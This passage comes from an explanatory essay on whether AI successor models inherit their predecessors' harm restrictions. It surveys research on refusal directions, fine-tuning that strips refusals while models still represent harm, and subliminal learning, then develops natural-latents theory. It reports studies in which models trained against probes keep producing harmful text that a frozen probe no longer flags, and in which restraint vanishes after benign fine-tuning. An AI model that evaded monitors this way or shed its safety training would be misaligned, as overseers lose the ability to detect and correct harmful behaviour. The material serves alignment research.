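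The researchers then computed a harmfulness direction from the first point and a refusal direction from the second. In Llama 2, the two had a cosine of about 0.1, so they were nearly perpendicular. Adding either direction could make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3, the harmfulness direction produced refusals in up to 94% of cases and the refusal direction in up to 100%. The harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect in the other two models.

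Steering along either direction can cause refusals, so Zhao and colleagues needed a task in which the two directions would have opposite effects. They added a question to each request, asking whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". Steering a harmless request along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". This is good evidence that the models use the harmfulness direction when they judge requests. The refusal direction may do something much simpler, such as making negative words more likely whatever the question is.

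When Llama 2 answers a harmful request, it seems to have usually recognised the harm. Zhao and colleagues used the harm score as a detector, and it flagged 94% of the harmful requests that Llama 2 had answered, compared with 59% for Llama 3 and 55% for Qwen2. Many of the newer models' failures could therefore be failures to recognise harm, though the detector's threshold may have been slightly wrong. Persuasive rewording also lowered the harm score in some cases, so recognition and refusal can fail together.

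Zhao and colleagues present their result as proof that representing harm and refraining from it can be separate, and they leave open whether larger models work the same way. But one such case is enough to invalidate the inference in premise 4, because a successor could inherit the representation of harm without the tendency to refrain from it.

### The same restriction, built in different ways

How a model gets from recognition to refusal also depends on how its developer trained it. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) used three methods to teach three base models to refuse. The first, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model to imitate example answers. The second adds written reasoning about why a request is safe or harmful. The third, ORPO, trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers.

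The first figure in each cell is the share of harmful requests, including those disguised as role-play or in code, that the model answered unsafely. The second is the share of harmless but alarming-sounding requests that it refused.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 65.5% / 6.0% | 72.1% / 0.4% | 33.3% / 17.2% |
| Imitation | 34.3% / 59.6% | 31.0% / 36.0% | 7.4% / 62.4% |
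| Imitation with reasoning | 6.7% / 42.8% | 7.9% / 0.8% | 4.3% / 24.0% |
| Paired answers | 1.2% / 34.4% | 0.0% / 31.6% | 3.8% / 32.0% |

Each method produced a refusal direction that differed from the base model's and from the other methods' directions. Training with reasoning produced the most distinctive direction in all three models.

Activation patching also showed that the components affecting refusal differed by training method. In Llama, after plain imitation, the largest effect came from a single attention head (a component that moves information between tokens), which worked against refusal, at −0.33 on the paper's normalised scale. After training with reasoning, the largest effect came from a different type of component in a late layer, which promoted refusal (+0.90). After training on paired answers, the effect was spread over many components.

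These differences matter for carrying a safety intervention from one model to the next. Steering Gemma towards refusal hardly affected its score on exam questions, but the same kind of steering reduced the imitation-trained Llama's accuracy from 35.5% to zero before the steering became useful.

Nguyen and colleagues didn't fully isolate the training method, because the paired-answer models also saw a different set of examples. Each refusal direction came from contrasting harmful prompts with harmless ones, so it may mix recognition of harm with refusal. The measurements were also somewhat noisy. When they ran one model twice under the same conditions, 7% of the harmless prompts in one set changed from refused to answered. Still, the differences between methods are large, and a developer who switches methods for the next model shouldn't assume that its refusals will work as before.

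### Losing the restraint while keeping the concept

Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned models to comply with harmful requests. The models began to answer harmful requests they hadn't seen in training, but the harm score for those requests hardly changed. The researchers report similar results for the refusal representation. If so, even a probe for refusal could fail to detect that a model has stopped refusing.

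*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) allows comparison across many more degrees of harmful behaviour. The study began with two models that readily comply with harmful requests: an early chat version of Mistral 7B without a moderation mechanism, and a modified Llama 3 8B that no longer tended to refuse. The researchers trained both models to produce activations that a probe would classify as harmless. In some runs they froze the probe, and in others they kept updating it as the model changed.

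They then scored the models' answers to 40 harmful requests from 0 (harmless or useless) to 1 (fully harmful). They also fitted new probes to test whether the models' activations still separated harmful text from benign text.

| Training signal | Mistral: harm in answers | Mistral: new probe's AUROC | Llama: harm in answers | Llama: new probe's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
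| One frozen probe | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| One updated probe | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| Sixteen updated nonlinear probes | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.87 |

An auditor who saw only the AUROCs could not tell the most harmful model from the least harmful one. Harm in Mistral's answers fell from 0.73 to 0.01, while its AUROC fell by only 0.03, which would normally suggest that the concept had become slightly weaker.

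The frozen probe failed because training moved the activations for harmful and benign text together until both were on the "harmless" side of its boundary. The model kept producing harmful text, but the probe no longer flagged it.

Even the safest models in the table explicitly refused in at most 1% of their responses. One model responded to a request for bomb-making instructions with a recipe for chicken fajitas, which it called a "bomb dish", and others often produced broken text. A successor could therefore score well on a test for harmful answers without having the restriction its developer intended.

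The researchers then trained some of the safer Llama models further on a few hundred harmless conversations. Harm in the answers of the model trained with sixteen updated probes rose from 0.09 to 0.83, so nearly all of its restraint disappeared. The three other models they tested also became unsafe. But for the original Llama 3 8B Instruct, with its developer's usual safety training, harm rose only from 0.11 to 0.12.

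The researchers suggest, but haven't tested, that the restraint in their own models was a small addition to a model that otherwise complied, and that further training overrode it. They measured only behaviour at this stage, so the result doesn't directly establish that the concept of harm survived. It does mean that two models that behave equally well can differ enormously in how well their restrictions withstand a benign update. The original Llama's restriction could fail too, since harm in its answers rose above 0.8 when the extra training included harmful conversations.

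For distillation, half of this comparison is still missing, because Tsatsos didn't count how often the distilled models refused.

### Can a restriction pass through unrelated data?

A successor might pick up its predecessor's restrictions without anyone teaching them. Developers increasingly train new models on text that older ones wrote, and in 2025 Cloud and colleagues found that such text can carry hidden traits, an effect they called subliminal learning.

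In the standard experiment, researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves owls and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard outputs that contain anything but numbers and fine-tune a "student" on the rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it often answers "owl". Cloud and colleagues found this effect when the teacher and student started from the same base model, but not when they started from different ones.

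A simplified version of their theoretical argument shows why the starting weights matter. Suppose both models start with weights θ₀, and a small change δ gives the teacher its trait. On any set of prompts, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jδ, where J records how much each output responds to each weight. If the student takes a small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by ηJᵀJδ, where η sets the size of the step. To see whether this moves the student towards the teacher's trait, one multiplies the step by δ:

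δ · (ηJᵀJδ) = η|Jδ|²

This can't be negative, so whatever the prompts are about, imitating the teacher moves the student partly in the direction of the weight change that produced the trait, unless that change doesn't affect the teacher's outputs on those prompts. A student with different starting weights has a different J, and its weights play different roles, so the argument gives no reason to expect it to acquire the trait.

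In most experiments, little or nothing passes between unrelated models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested whether preferences for cats, dogs and tigers pass between OLMo and Qwen. A Qwen student trained on numbers from an OLMo teacher that preferred tigers chose tigers 2.6% of the time, compared with 8.4% before training. Transfer from Qwen to OLMo didn't work either. *Beyond Owls* (2026) tested a skill, counting letters. A teacher that had learned it passed some of it to a student with the same base model through answers to unrelated questions. A student with a different base model scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for a control.

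*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) varied what teacher and student had in common. It used small Pythia models, all trained on the same collection of text, and compared each student with controls trained on numbers from a model without the preference. The last column includes only students that beat every control, so it overstates the typical effect, especially in the lower rows.

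| What teacher and student share | Students that beat every control | Median rise in the preference among those students |
|---|---|---|
| All their trained weights | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Random starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

The effect can therefore occur without shared weights, but it is far weaker. Most of it disappears even when two models start from identical random weights but are trained on the same data in a different order. In the larger OLMo models, the median rise was 9.6 points for identical models and between 2.1 and 3.4 points when the starting weights, the training text or both differed.

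Researchers still disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect disappeared when they trained all of a student's weights. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) found that a fully trained student named cats only 3% of the time, compared with 87% for a student with the smallest possible LoRA. But they also found that full training can pass on the trait with much more data, and Tang and colleagues got full training to pass on a trait in Pythia. LoRA limits how far the student can change, and such limits seem to strengthen the effect.

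Nief's group also found that an inherited trait can depend on context. One student learned a preference for wolves while its instructions called it ChatGPT. It mentioned wolves in 98% of its answers with those instructions but in only 13% without them, close to the 9% rate before training. According to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), students also often gain a stronger preference for something similar to the teacher's favourite than for the favourite itself. If restrictions spread in the same way, a successor might inherit a vague reluctance about related topics, or one that applies only in some deployments.

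These experiments give little support to the hope that a successor trained from scratch would absorb its predecessor's restrictions from ordinary outputs. Such a successor resembles the bottom row of the table at best. However, the experiments mostly concern favourite animals, and a learned restriction on harm may behave differently.

Such a successor could still learn restrictions from text that shows them. Feng and colleagues discuss experiments in which preferences passed between model families through written answers, even after filtering. Later work found that people and AI judges could often spot traces of the preferences in those answers. So a developer can pass on a restriction by including examples of refusals in the new model's training data, but the model then learns it from the examples in the usual way.

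### How easily could a developer teach it again?

The loss of a restriction matters less if it is easy to restore, and there is reason to expect this, since a successor that already represents harm only needs to learn what to do about it. Nguyen and colleagues found signs of this in eight of their nine trained models, where activations in the first layer already contributed to refusal. They take this to mean that harm concepts come from the original training on text.

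Teaching a model to refuse can also take a modest amount of data. Nguyen's group used at most 20,000 training examples, and with paired answers, Gemma's rate of unsafe replies fell from 72.1% to zero. Their Qwen base model refused 17.2% of the harmless requests that sounded alarming before they had taught it to refuse anything. It may have learned this from chatbot conversations in its training text.

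The stronger claim, that base models already contain a working restriction, has less support. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) followed OLMo from its base version through several stages of further training. The base model rarely refused, and intervening on its estimated refusal direction had almost no effect. After the first stage of instruction tuning, the model had a direction where intervening did change refusal, and later stages mostly preserved it. This fits Zhao's account, in which representing harm and refusing are separate steps.

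*The Alignment Veto* (2025) found a similar pattern in 26 models, using culturally sensitive questions. Base models almost never refused, while most models with safety training refused sensitive questions more often than other questions. When models did answer, their accuracy rose with training, from about 0.48 in base models to 0.66 in fully tuned ones. Safety training had taught the models to refuse without removing their knowledge. Developers can restore such refusals fairly easily, but a model that fails to refuse still has the knowledge to answer.

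How well a model learns to refrain from harm depends on the training method. When Nguyen and colleagues tested their models on a harder set of disguised requests, plain imitation had lowered Llama's rate of unsafe replies only from 55.5% to 47.8%, and had made it refuse more than half of the harmless requests that sounded alarming. A developer who tested only the easier requests would have seen a much larger improvement.

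The outcome also depends on the model's earlier training data. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared six versions of a model that differed in the last part of their original training. After imitation training, all six refused at similar rates. After the same further training on paired answers, the version whose earlier data emphasised safety refused harmful requests significantly more often than four of the other five. So training that restores a restriction in one successor may work less well in another, even if the two refused at similar rates beforehand.

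All of this evidence comes from models that first learned from large amounts of human text, which is full of people describing, condemning and refusing harmful acts. The experiments suggest that re-teaching a successor to refuse harm is practical if it was trained on similar text, provided that someone chooses to do it and tests the result on difficult cases. A successor trained mainly on simulations or machine-generated data may not have learned what harm is, so its developer might have to teach it that before teaching it to refuse.

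## When is translation between two world models guaranteed?

A successor trained on unfamiliar data may have no variable that its developer would recognise as harm. Someone might still be able to work out harm from the variables it does have, just as one can work out where a diamond is from a list of what occupies each point in space. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a theorem about when this must be possible. The theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about some part of the world but may explain it in completely different ways. Here, Alice is the parent model and Bob is its successor.

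### What Alice and Bob must have in common

Alice and Bob each have a probability model of at least two observable things, X₁ and X₂, such as two camera feeds. Each model also has latent variables, hidden quantities that explain the observations. A doctor's model might explain a cough and a fever with a latent variable for flu. Alice wants to be sure that someone could compute her latent from Bob's, whatever latent Bob uses.

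The theorem first assumes agreement on observables, which means that both agents give every combination of observations the same probability:

P(X₁, X₂ | Alice's model) = P(X₁, X₂ | Bob's model)

It also assumes that each agent's latent Λ explains everything the two observations share. Wentworth and Lorell call this mediation. Once one knows Λ, neither observation helps to predict the other:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

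Rolls of a biased die have this property. Early rolls help predict later ones only because they reveal the bias, so they don't help someone who already knows it.

The last condition, redundancy, applies only to Alice's latent. One must be able to work it out from either observation alone:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

For example, almost any small patch of a photograph of a bicycle reveals the bicycle's colour. A latent that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is called a natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell proved that, under the two assumptions, Alice has her guarantee if and only if her latent is natural.

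### The proof in both directions

The first half of the proof shows that Bob's latent determines anything that each observation reveals on its own. Wentworth and Lorell prove this with diagrams, but a little algebra is enough for two observations and a yes-or-no concept.

Suppose the concept is "injured" and each observation reveals it with certainty. Let p be the probability of an injury given any particular value of Bob's latent. Since Bob's latent mediates, the observations are independent given that value, so the probability that both reveal an injury is p². But the observations always agree, so this probability must also be p. Since p = p² only if p is 0 or 1, every value of Bob's latent determines whether someone was injured. The same argument, applied to one value at a time, works for concepts with more than two values.

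Agreement on observables matters because the argument takes place in Bob's model. Alice is certain that the two observations never contradict each other, and the proof requires Bob to be certain of it too.

The second half shows why Alice needs redundancy, which means that her concept can be computed from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone. Bob may use any latent that mediates, including X₁ itself, because once he knows X₁, X₂ adds no information about it. The guarantee covers this choice only if Alice's concept can be computed from X₁ alone. Bob could also have chosen X₂, so the concept must be computable from X₂ alone as well.

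A Bob who explains the world by memorising one observation is an unusual agent, and a real successor may be nothing like him. If a concept fails the redundancy test, Bob may still have it, but Alice has no guarantee that he does.

The proof also works if the parent's concept doesn't mediate. Requiring Alice's latents to mediate mainly excludes uninformative ones, such as a latent that always has the same value. To preserve a particular restriction, a developer needs its concept to be readable from each observation and the successor's latents to explain everything the observations share.

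### Temperature and the majority of a thousand flips

The temperature of a gas nearly meets the conditions. Once the gas in a closed container has settled, measuring one small region gives a very precise estimate of the temperature of the whole container. Given the temperature, the detailed motions in distant regions are approximately independent, because chaos destroys any other connection between them.

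This example could help de Blanc's agent, which lost its definition of heat when it replaced classical physics with quantum physics, but only with different observables. Wentworth and Lorell use the detailed states of the gas, which a quantum model would describe differently. To apply the theorem across the two theories, one has to choose observables that both predict, such as readings from thermometers at opposite ends of the container. If both models give those readings the same probabilities and the quantum model explains why the readings match, one can compute the temperature from the quantum model's latents.

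Real thermometers never match perfectly, but the theorem has an approximate version, which measures errors in bits of entropy. If each observation alone leaves at most ε_red bits of uncertainty about Alice's concept, and Bob's latent falls short of mediation by at most ε_med bits, then Bob's latent leaves at most ε_med + 2ε_red bits of uncertainty about the concept.

Wentworth and Lorell work through the example of a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Someone flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then flips it another 1,000 times. The second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side was more common in the first. Since the coin's bias explains everything the two batches share, knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the more common side, compared with 1 bit for a single fair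 flip. Most of this uncertainty comes from coins that are very nearly fair.

### A concept of harm that passes and one that fails

This invented example applies the theorem to harm. A boxing gym has two documents for each visitor. A witness statement records whether the visitor was hurt and whether they had agreed to fight. A medical report records their blood group and whether they were hurt. Half the visitors were hurt, half had agreed to fight, and injury, agreement and blood group are all independent.

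| Alice's concept | Readable from the statement | Readable from the medical record | Explains everything the records share | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injured | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Injured without consent | Yes | No | No | No |
| Injured, and whether they consented | Yes | No | Yes | No |

"Injured" is a natural latent, so it can be computed from any latent that Bob might use to explain the two records. "Injured without consent" is not a natural latent, because the medical record alone doesn't always determine it. The record rules it out for an uninjured visitor but leaves even odds for an injured one. On average, half a bit of uncertainty remains.

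So Bob can explain the records with "injured" as his only latent. His predictions are exactly as good as Alice's, and he knows that half the statements will report consent. But he treats consent as an incidental detail of the statement, like blood group in the medical record, so his latent doesn't distinguish a willing boxer from the victim of an assault. If someone used this latent alone to translate a rule against injuring people without consent, the translated rule would half forbid every injury, much as the rule in de Blanc's corridor half forbade a location.

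Bob can still read the statement when he has it, but he has no reason to represent consent in his explanation of the two records.

Alice may be able to recover her guarantee by looking for more evidence of consent. If the gym also keeps a signed form from everyone who agrees to fight, the form and the statement both reveal consent, and "agreed" is a natural latent over those two documents. If Bob's latents explain what each pair of documents shares, one can compute "injured" and "agreed" from them, and therefore "injured without consent". *Why Care About Natural Latents?* similarly predicts that most everyday concepts will turn out to be structures built from several natural latents.

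The example suggests that the parts of harm most at risk are those that leave few traces. A broken leg shows up in X-rays, bills and the way the person walks. But when someone agrees to something under pressure, the only trace may be their signature, and what they privately wanted may leave no trace outside their own memory.

### When the successor predicts better than its parent

Developers build more capable successors partly to get better predictions, so a successor will disagree with its parent about many observables. The approximate theorem allows small errors in mediation and redundancy, but it still assumes that the agents agree exactly about X₁ and X₂.

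*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, by the theory's developers, had already shown why this assumption is hard to relax. It describes a channel that receives a message of one million bits and outputs another million. Alice is almost certain that the output is a copy of the message, while Bob is almost certain that the channel is broken and the output is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in a quadrillion.

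Alice's natural latent is the entire message, since the two ends of the channel share all of it. Bob's is empty, because he thinks they share nothing. Each latent meets the conditions to within about a billionth of a bit under its agent's model, yet Alice's contains a million bits and Bob's contains none. The divergence between the two agents' predictions is only about 50 bits, the same as the surprise from 50 fair coin flips.

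A language model could easily move that far from its parent. If a successor's predictions are better by an average of 0.01 bits per word, the difference reaches 50 bits after 5,000 words. The successor may still have its parent's concepts, but a divergence this small doesn't guarantee it.

In a comment on the post, one reader questions whether the result is undesirable. A short paper about a decisive experiment may rightly lead someone to divide the brain into different parts, even though the paper contains very little information compared with a brain. Another reader points out that Alice and Bob believe in very different worlds, and that models trained on slightly different data probably won't differ in that way. Both are fair points about how often the problem will arise. But the first does little to help someone whose restriction relied on the old division, however good the reason for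 replacing that division.

The developers also tried to repair the theorem by choosing latents differently. One method draws a new random version of an observation based on what the other observations imply. In the channel example, the resulting latents still differ by about a million bits, but the agents agree to within about 100 bits on what each value implies about the observations. The developers later proved a general bound for this method, but they call the bound mediocre because it gets worse as the number of observables grows.

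Wentworth and Lorell's main reply is that Alice and Bob need to agree only about some observables, X₁ and X₂, which don't have to include everything in their world models. When a reader of *Why Care About Natural Latents?* asked about AIs that learn from data humans can't use, the author likewise answered that the agents can learn from different sources and disagree about other parts of the world.

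This reply works in many cases. Bob might be far better than Alice at predicting protein shapes or share prices, and the guarantee for "injured" would still hold as long as they agree about the gym's records. The reply helps less if Bob's extra knowledge concerns those records. Suppose he discovers that the gym's doctor sometimes hides injuries. The records can now contradict each other, so he no longer agrees with Alice about the observables that supported the guarantee.

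Alice could choose observables that are simple enough for everyone to predict, but these may support only shallow concepts. Suppose two cameras watch the diamond in the SmartVault, and a thief could feed both of them the same false picture. Either feed is enough to determine whether the cameras show a diamond, but not whether the diamond is really there. The theorem would then guarantee that Alice and Bob share the concept that the human simulator reports, but not the one its developers wanted.

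### Divided differently, or explained badly

Alice and Bob must also divide the observations in the same way. Suppose Bob receives the gym's data split differently, with every entry about injuries in one file and every entry about consent and blood groups in the other. The two files are independent, so he can model the relationship between them with an empty latent. The data are the same as before, but "injured" can no longer be read from both parts, so translation is no longer guaranteed.

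Wentworth and Lorell usually think of X₁ and X₂ as separated in space or time. A successor that deals with the physical world will probably have some use for that division. This is less clear for a system whose sensors combine their readings before the system receives them.

It is also unclear what counts as Bob's latent if he is a language model. It could be the model's complete internal state after reading X₁, because that state carries everything the model will use to predict what follows. But a transformer keeps activations for every earlier token, so its complete state is roughly a re-encoding of the text and mediates for the same trivial reason as X₁ itself. The theorem then implies only that researchers could work out "injured" from a copy of a document that reveals it.

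Researchers would learn more if they found a small set of activations that mediates between two sets of observations, meaning that it explains everything the two sets share. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* gives the example of a neural network that predicts die rolls. If some activations explain everything the first 100 rolls share with the next 100, those activations must encode the die's bias. A similar test for harm would check whether a few activations explain everything that two independent accounts of an injury share, something an ordinary probe doesn't test.

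### How much noise a shared concept can stand

The gym's records never contain mistakes, and the exact theorem depends on that. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share*, a post from June 2026, compares three ways to measure what two observations have in common. The first, Gács–Körner common information, is the most information that can be worked out with certainty from either observation alone. The second is mutual information, which Yetman applies to activations. The third, Wyner common information, is the least information a latent needs to explain everything the two observations share.

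Each of these quantities is at least as large as the one before it, and an exact natural latent exists only if all three are equal. The table gives them in bits for two records that each contain a single yes-or-no entry. The last figure in the middle row comes from applying the post's formula to its example.

| Second record | Gács–Körner | Mutual information | Wyner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always copies the first | 1 | 1 | 1 |
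| Replaced by a random guess 1% of the time | 0 | 0.955 | 0.995 |
| Wrong 10% of the time | 0 | 0.531 | 0.873 |

With 1% noise, the records still share nearly all their information, but nothing can be read from both with certainty. Almost any real concept of harm would therefore fail the exact test, and only the approximate version could guarantee its translation.

*Approximate natural latents have exact prices*, the same author's next post, from July 2026, calculates how small the errors can be when the two observations are noisy measurements that follow bell curves. The redundancy error is how much an observer who has seen one measurement would still learn about the latent from the other. If the measurements have correlation ρ and the latent explains everything they share, the smallest possible error for each measurement is ½ log₂(1 + ρ).

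| Correlation | Smallest redundancy error |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.29 bits |
| 0.9 | 0.46 bits |
| 0.99 | 0.50 bits |
| Exactly 1 | 0 |

As the measurements become more alike, the error rises towards half a bit, but it is zero when they are identical. If the latent is allowed to leave some of the shared information unexplained, the best balance for nearly identical measurements is about a fifth of a bit for each of the two errors.

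The author concludes that two observers with different views of the same world never share exactly the same concept, and applies this to humans and AI. But the practical difference can be tiny. Suppose Alice and Bob each roll the same biased die a million times. Adding Bob's rolls to Alice's would double her data and halve the variance of her estimate, a gain of half a bit no matter how much data she started with. Both already know the bias to within a small fraction of a percentage point, so the extra half bit would change only the later decimal places of her estimate.

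A restriction usually depends on which side of a line a case falls, so it is more like the question of whether heads or tails won. Alice and Bob would nearly always agree about whether an injury was serious, and they would disagree mostly about borderline injuries.

The average error can also be small even when translation fails completely in rare situations. If one case in a thousand is equally likely to count as harm or not, it adds only 0.001 bits to the average uncertainty. A successor that acts in situations its parent rarely encountered might face such cases far more often, and the original bound wouldn't cover them.

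A concept with several components might lose them one at a time. The *Introduction* to the same series of posts previews a result for variables that follow a bell curve, in which the best shared concept keeps the components that the observers' views strongly share and drops the weakly shared ones entirely. More components disappear, one by one, as the views move apart. If harm behaved like this, a successor could keep a sharp concept of bodily injury but have no concept of humiliation, and a test that used only bodily injuries would not detect the loss.

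### Condensation

A natural latent is a single variable that every observation under study must reveal, but most concepts matter to only some observations. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) deals with many such concepts together. *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) explains the theory and works out how the two are connected.

In condensation, a model assigns each latent to the group of observations it helps to explain. To score the model on any group of observations, one compares their entropy with the total entropy of the latents that contribute to at least one of them, counting only what each latent adds to those above it. The total is never smaller than the entropy of the observations, and a model is a perfect condensation if the two are equal for every group.

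This example uses the gym's three documents without the blood groups. One model has separate latents for "injured" and "agreed". Another combines both facts in a single latent that contributes to all three documents. The scores are in bits.

| Documents | Entropy | Score with separate latents | Score with one combined latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical record | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Consent form | 1 | 1 | 2 |
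| Witness statement | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| All three | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The combined latent does badly on the medical record because it includes consent, which isn't needed for that record. The separate latents match the entropy everywhere, so they are a perfect condensation.

Eisenstat proved that any two perfect condensations of the same observations have equivalent concepts, if each latent is combined with the latents for larger groups that include its own group. In the gym example, one could therefore compute both "injured" and "agreed" from any other perfect condensation. A single natural latent over all three documents would be useless here, because no fact appears in all of them.

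A further theorem, which Eisenstat calls the objectivity theorem in *Research directions in condensation*, covers imperfect condensations. It allows for information about one concept that has leaked into neighbouring concepts, so recovering one of Alice's latents may require a larger set of Bob's. Gillen and Chiang also show that one can build a condensation from any natural latent with at most twice the error, and that the agreement between two natural latents is a special case of Eisenstat's result.

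Condensation gives Alice a richer guarantee than Wentworth and Lorell's theorem does, but it assumes more about Bob. The theorem covers any successor whose latents mediate, while condensation requires the successor's whole model to be well organised. Gillen and Chiang show how a good predictor can fail to meet this requirement. In their example, 36 points form four clusters, and the clusters form two groups. A model that predicts each point from all the earlier ones scores perfectly on the full set but badly on most smaller sets. A model with latents for the clusters and groups does much better on the smaller sets. Today's language models also predict each token from the earlier ones, so accurate prediction alone wouldn't show that a successor has the required organisation.

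Condensation shares some of the earlier difficulties. Demski (2026) explains in *Condensation and relevance* that both theories assume from the start that the agents' models correspond on a few given variables, such as the readings of scientific instruments. Good condensations also require each latent to be readable from a small number of observations, so translation remains hard to guarantee for a concept that leaves few traces.

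### A translation that nobody can find or that the successor ignores

If the assumptions hold, "injured" can in principle be computed from the successor's latents, but the theorem sets no limit on how difficult the computation is. For example, Bob's latent could be an encrypted copy of the medical record. It would mediate as well as the original, but nobody without the key could work out from it whether the visitor was hurt, and a linear probe would almost certainly fail. Of the four things that might carry over to a successor, the theorem guarantees only the information.

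A successor with enough computing power might replace "injured" with thousands of variables that describe damage to particular tissues. Together, these variables would determine whether someone was injured, so the theorem would still hold. But the successor might have no single variable that a restriction could refer to, so its developers would have to discover which combinations of variables mean that someone is injured. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that even agents who are trying to communicate would have to work out which words refer to which latent variables.

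Even after its developers find the translation, the successor may not act on it, because the theorem doesn't cover the successor's goals or actions. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* says that an AI meant to pursue human values must connect its own goals to the concepts it shares with people, and that tracking those concepts as "quoted human concepts" isn't enough.

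## Do models agree because of the world or because of shared training data?

The natural latents theorem guarantees a translation only between systems that meet its conditions, and nobody can check those conditions for a successor that doesn't exist yet. But developers may not need a guarantee if capable systems tend to arrive at the same concepts. Separately trained language models represent harmful requests in partly similar ways, with exceptions such as Gemma. If the structure of the world causes this similarity, far more capable successors should share it. If the similarity comes from the human text these models learned from, it may last only as long as developers keep training on such text.

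### Two hypotheses of convergence

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case for convergence. It proposes that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Photographs and sentences are like the shadows, and a network that gets good enough at predicting them would have to recover the objects that cast them.

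To measure agreement, Huh and colleagues fed pictures from Wikipedia to image models and the captions to language models. For each picture, they listed the ten other pictures that the image model represented most similarly. They did the same for its caption with the language model, then calculated what share of the two lists matched. The average share is the mutual nearest-neighbour score, which is 1 if the lists are always identical.

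For example, suppose two models process the sentence "a man stabs a stranger" and we compare only its two nearest neighbours in each. In the first model, these are "a woman shoots a stranger" and "a surgeon cuts a patient". In the second, they are "a woman shoots a stranger" and "a thief robs a shop". The lists share one sentence out of two, so the score is 0.5. The first model seems to group sentences by injury and the second by crime.

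Among 78 image models, those that solved more tasks agreed more with one another. Better language models also agreed more with image models, but the highest score was only 0.16. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between that score and perfect agreement is noise or a sign of major differences.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three causes of convergence. The more tasks a model must do, the fewer representations work well for all of them, so general training leaves less room for variety. A larger network is more likely to be able to express the best representation, if one exists. Networks also favour simple solutions, perhaps more strongly as they grow. All three pressures increase with scale, so the hypothesis predicts that a more capable general-purpose successor will agree with today's best models more closely than they agree with each other. The prediction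 doesn't cover a system built for one narrow task, which may find shortcuts that have little to do with the rest of reality.

Huh and colleagues also describe an idealised world in which convergence would be exact. The world is a series of events, and each kind of event always produces one particular picture and one particular sentence. A network learns which observations tend to occur close together. Under mild conditions, its best strategy is to give observations a and b activations f(a) and f(b) such that

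f(a)·f(b) = log( P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ) + a constant

If two events each occur in 10% of periods and occur together in 4%, the fraction is 0.04/(0.1 × 0.1), or 4, so they coincide four times as often as they would by chance. Counting pictures gives the same fraction as counting sentences, because each event has exactly one picture and one sentence. A network trained only on the pictures therefore learns the same similarities as one trained only on the sentences. Huh and colleagues found something similar with colours, where statistics from images and from text both produced roughly the arrangement that people perceive.

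In *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, an interview on the AI alignment podcast AXRP, Wentworth explains his natural abstraction hypothesis by describing abstraction as mostly a matter of how the world is structured. Evolution and training both select systems that do well in that world, and he expects those systems to reflect its structure internally. One of his examples is the bacterium *E. coli*, which finds sugar by tracking whether the concentration is rising. If it is, the bacterium keeps swimming, and if not, it tumbles and sets off in a random direction. The concentration summarises the positions of an enormous number of molecules, and both a bacterium and a chemist can use this summary.

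Wentworth's hypothesis predicts that many human concepts will remain available to a far more capable successor, even if it has different sensors and a different design. It doesn't predict that the successor's activations will have the same nearest neighbours as its parent's. The successor could have the concept of injury but arrange examples of injuries differently, so a low similarity score is stronger evidence against Huh's hypothesis than against Wentworth's.

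### A shared human record

The rival explanation is that current models agree because they are trained on similar data with similar methods. People photograph things they find interesting, frame them in conventional ways, and write about the same things. An image model and a language model can both learn about cars from this record even if a non-human observer wouldn't single cars out. The record also covers a narrow range of sizes, with far more about dogs and chairs than about quarks and galaxies. Most of the networks are also biased toward simple, smooth solutions.

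Researchers who favour convergence accept part of this. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) acknowledges that Llama, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo learn from overlapping collections of web pages, books and code, and that completely independent training data is unattainable at this scale. It also reports that networks with the same architectures but random weights show almost no similarity, so the architecture alone can't produce the agreement. Huh and colleagues mention another human influence, that researchers often try to build systems that think like people.

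*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models agree but does not accept what Huh and colleagues infer from it. It objects that the probabilities of events in the world are not themselves a representation, so representations could not converge to them.

A natural reply to the shared-data explanation is that narrow data is a temporary limitation. On this view, a capable system that is also trained on satellite images, medical scans, protein structures and every other available measurement should converge on a model of the whole world, whatever its first dataset contained.

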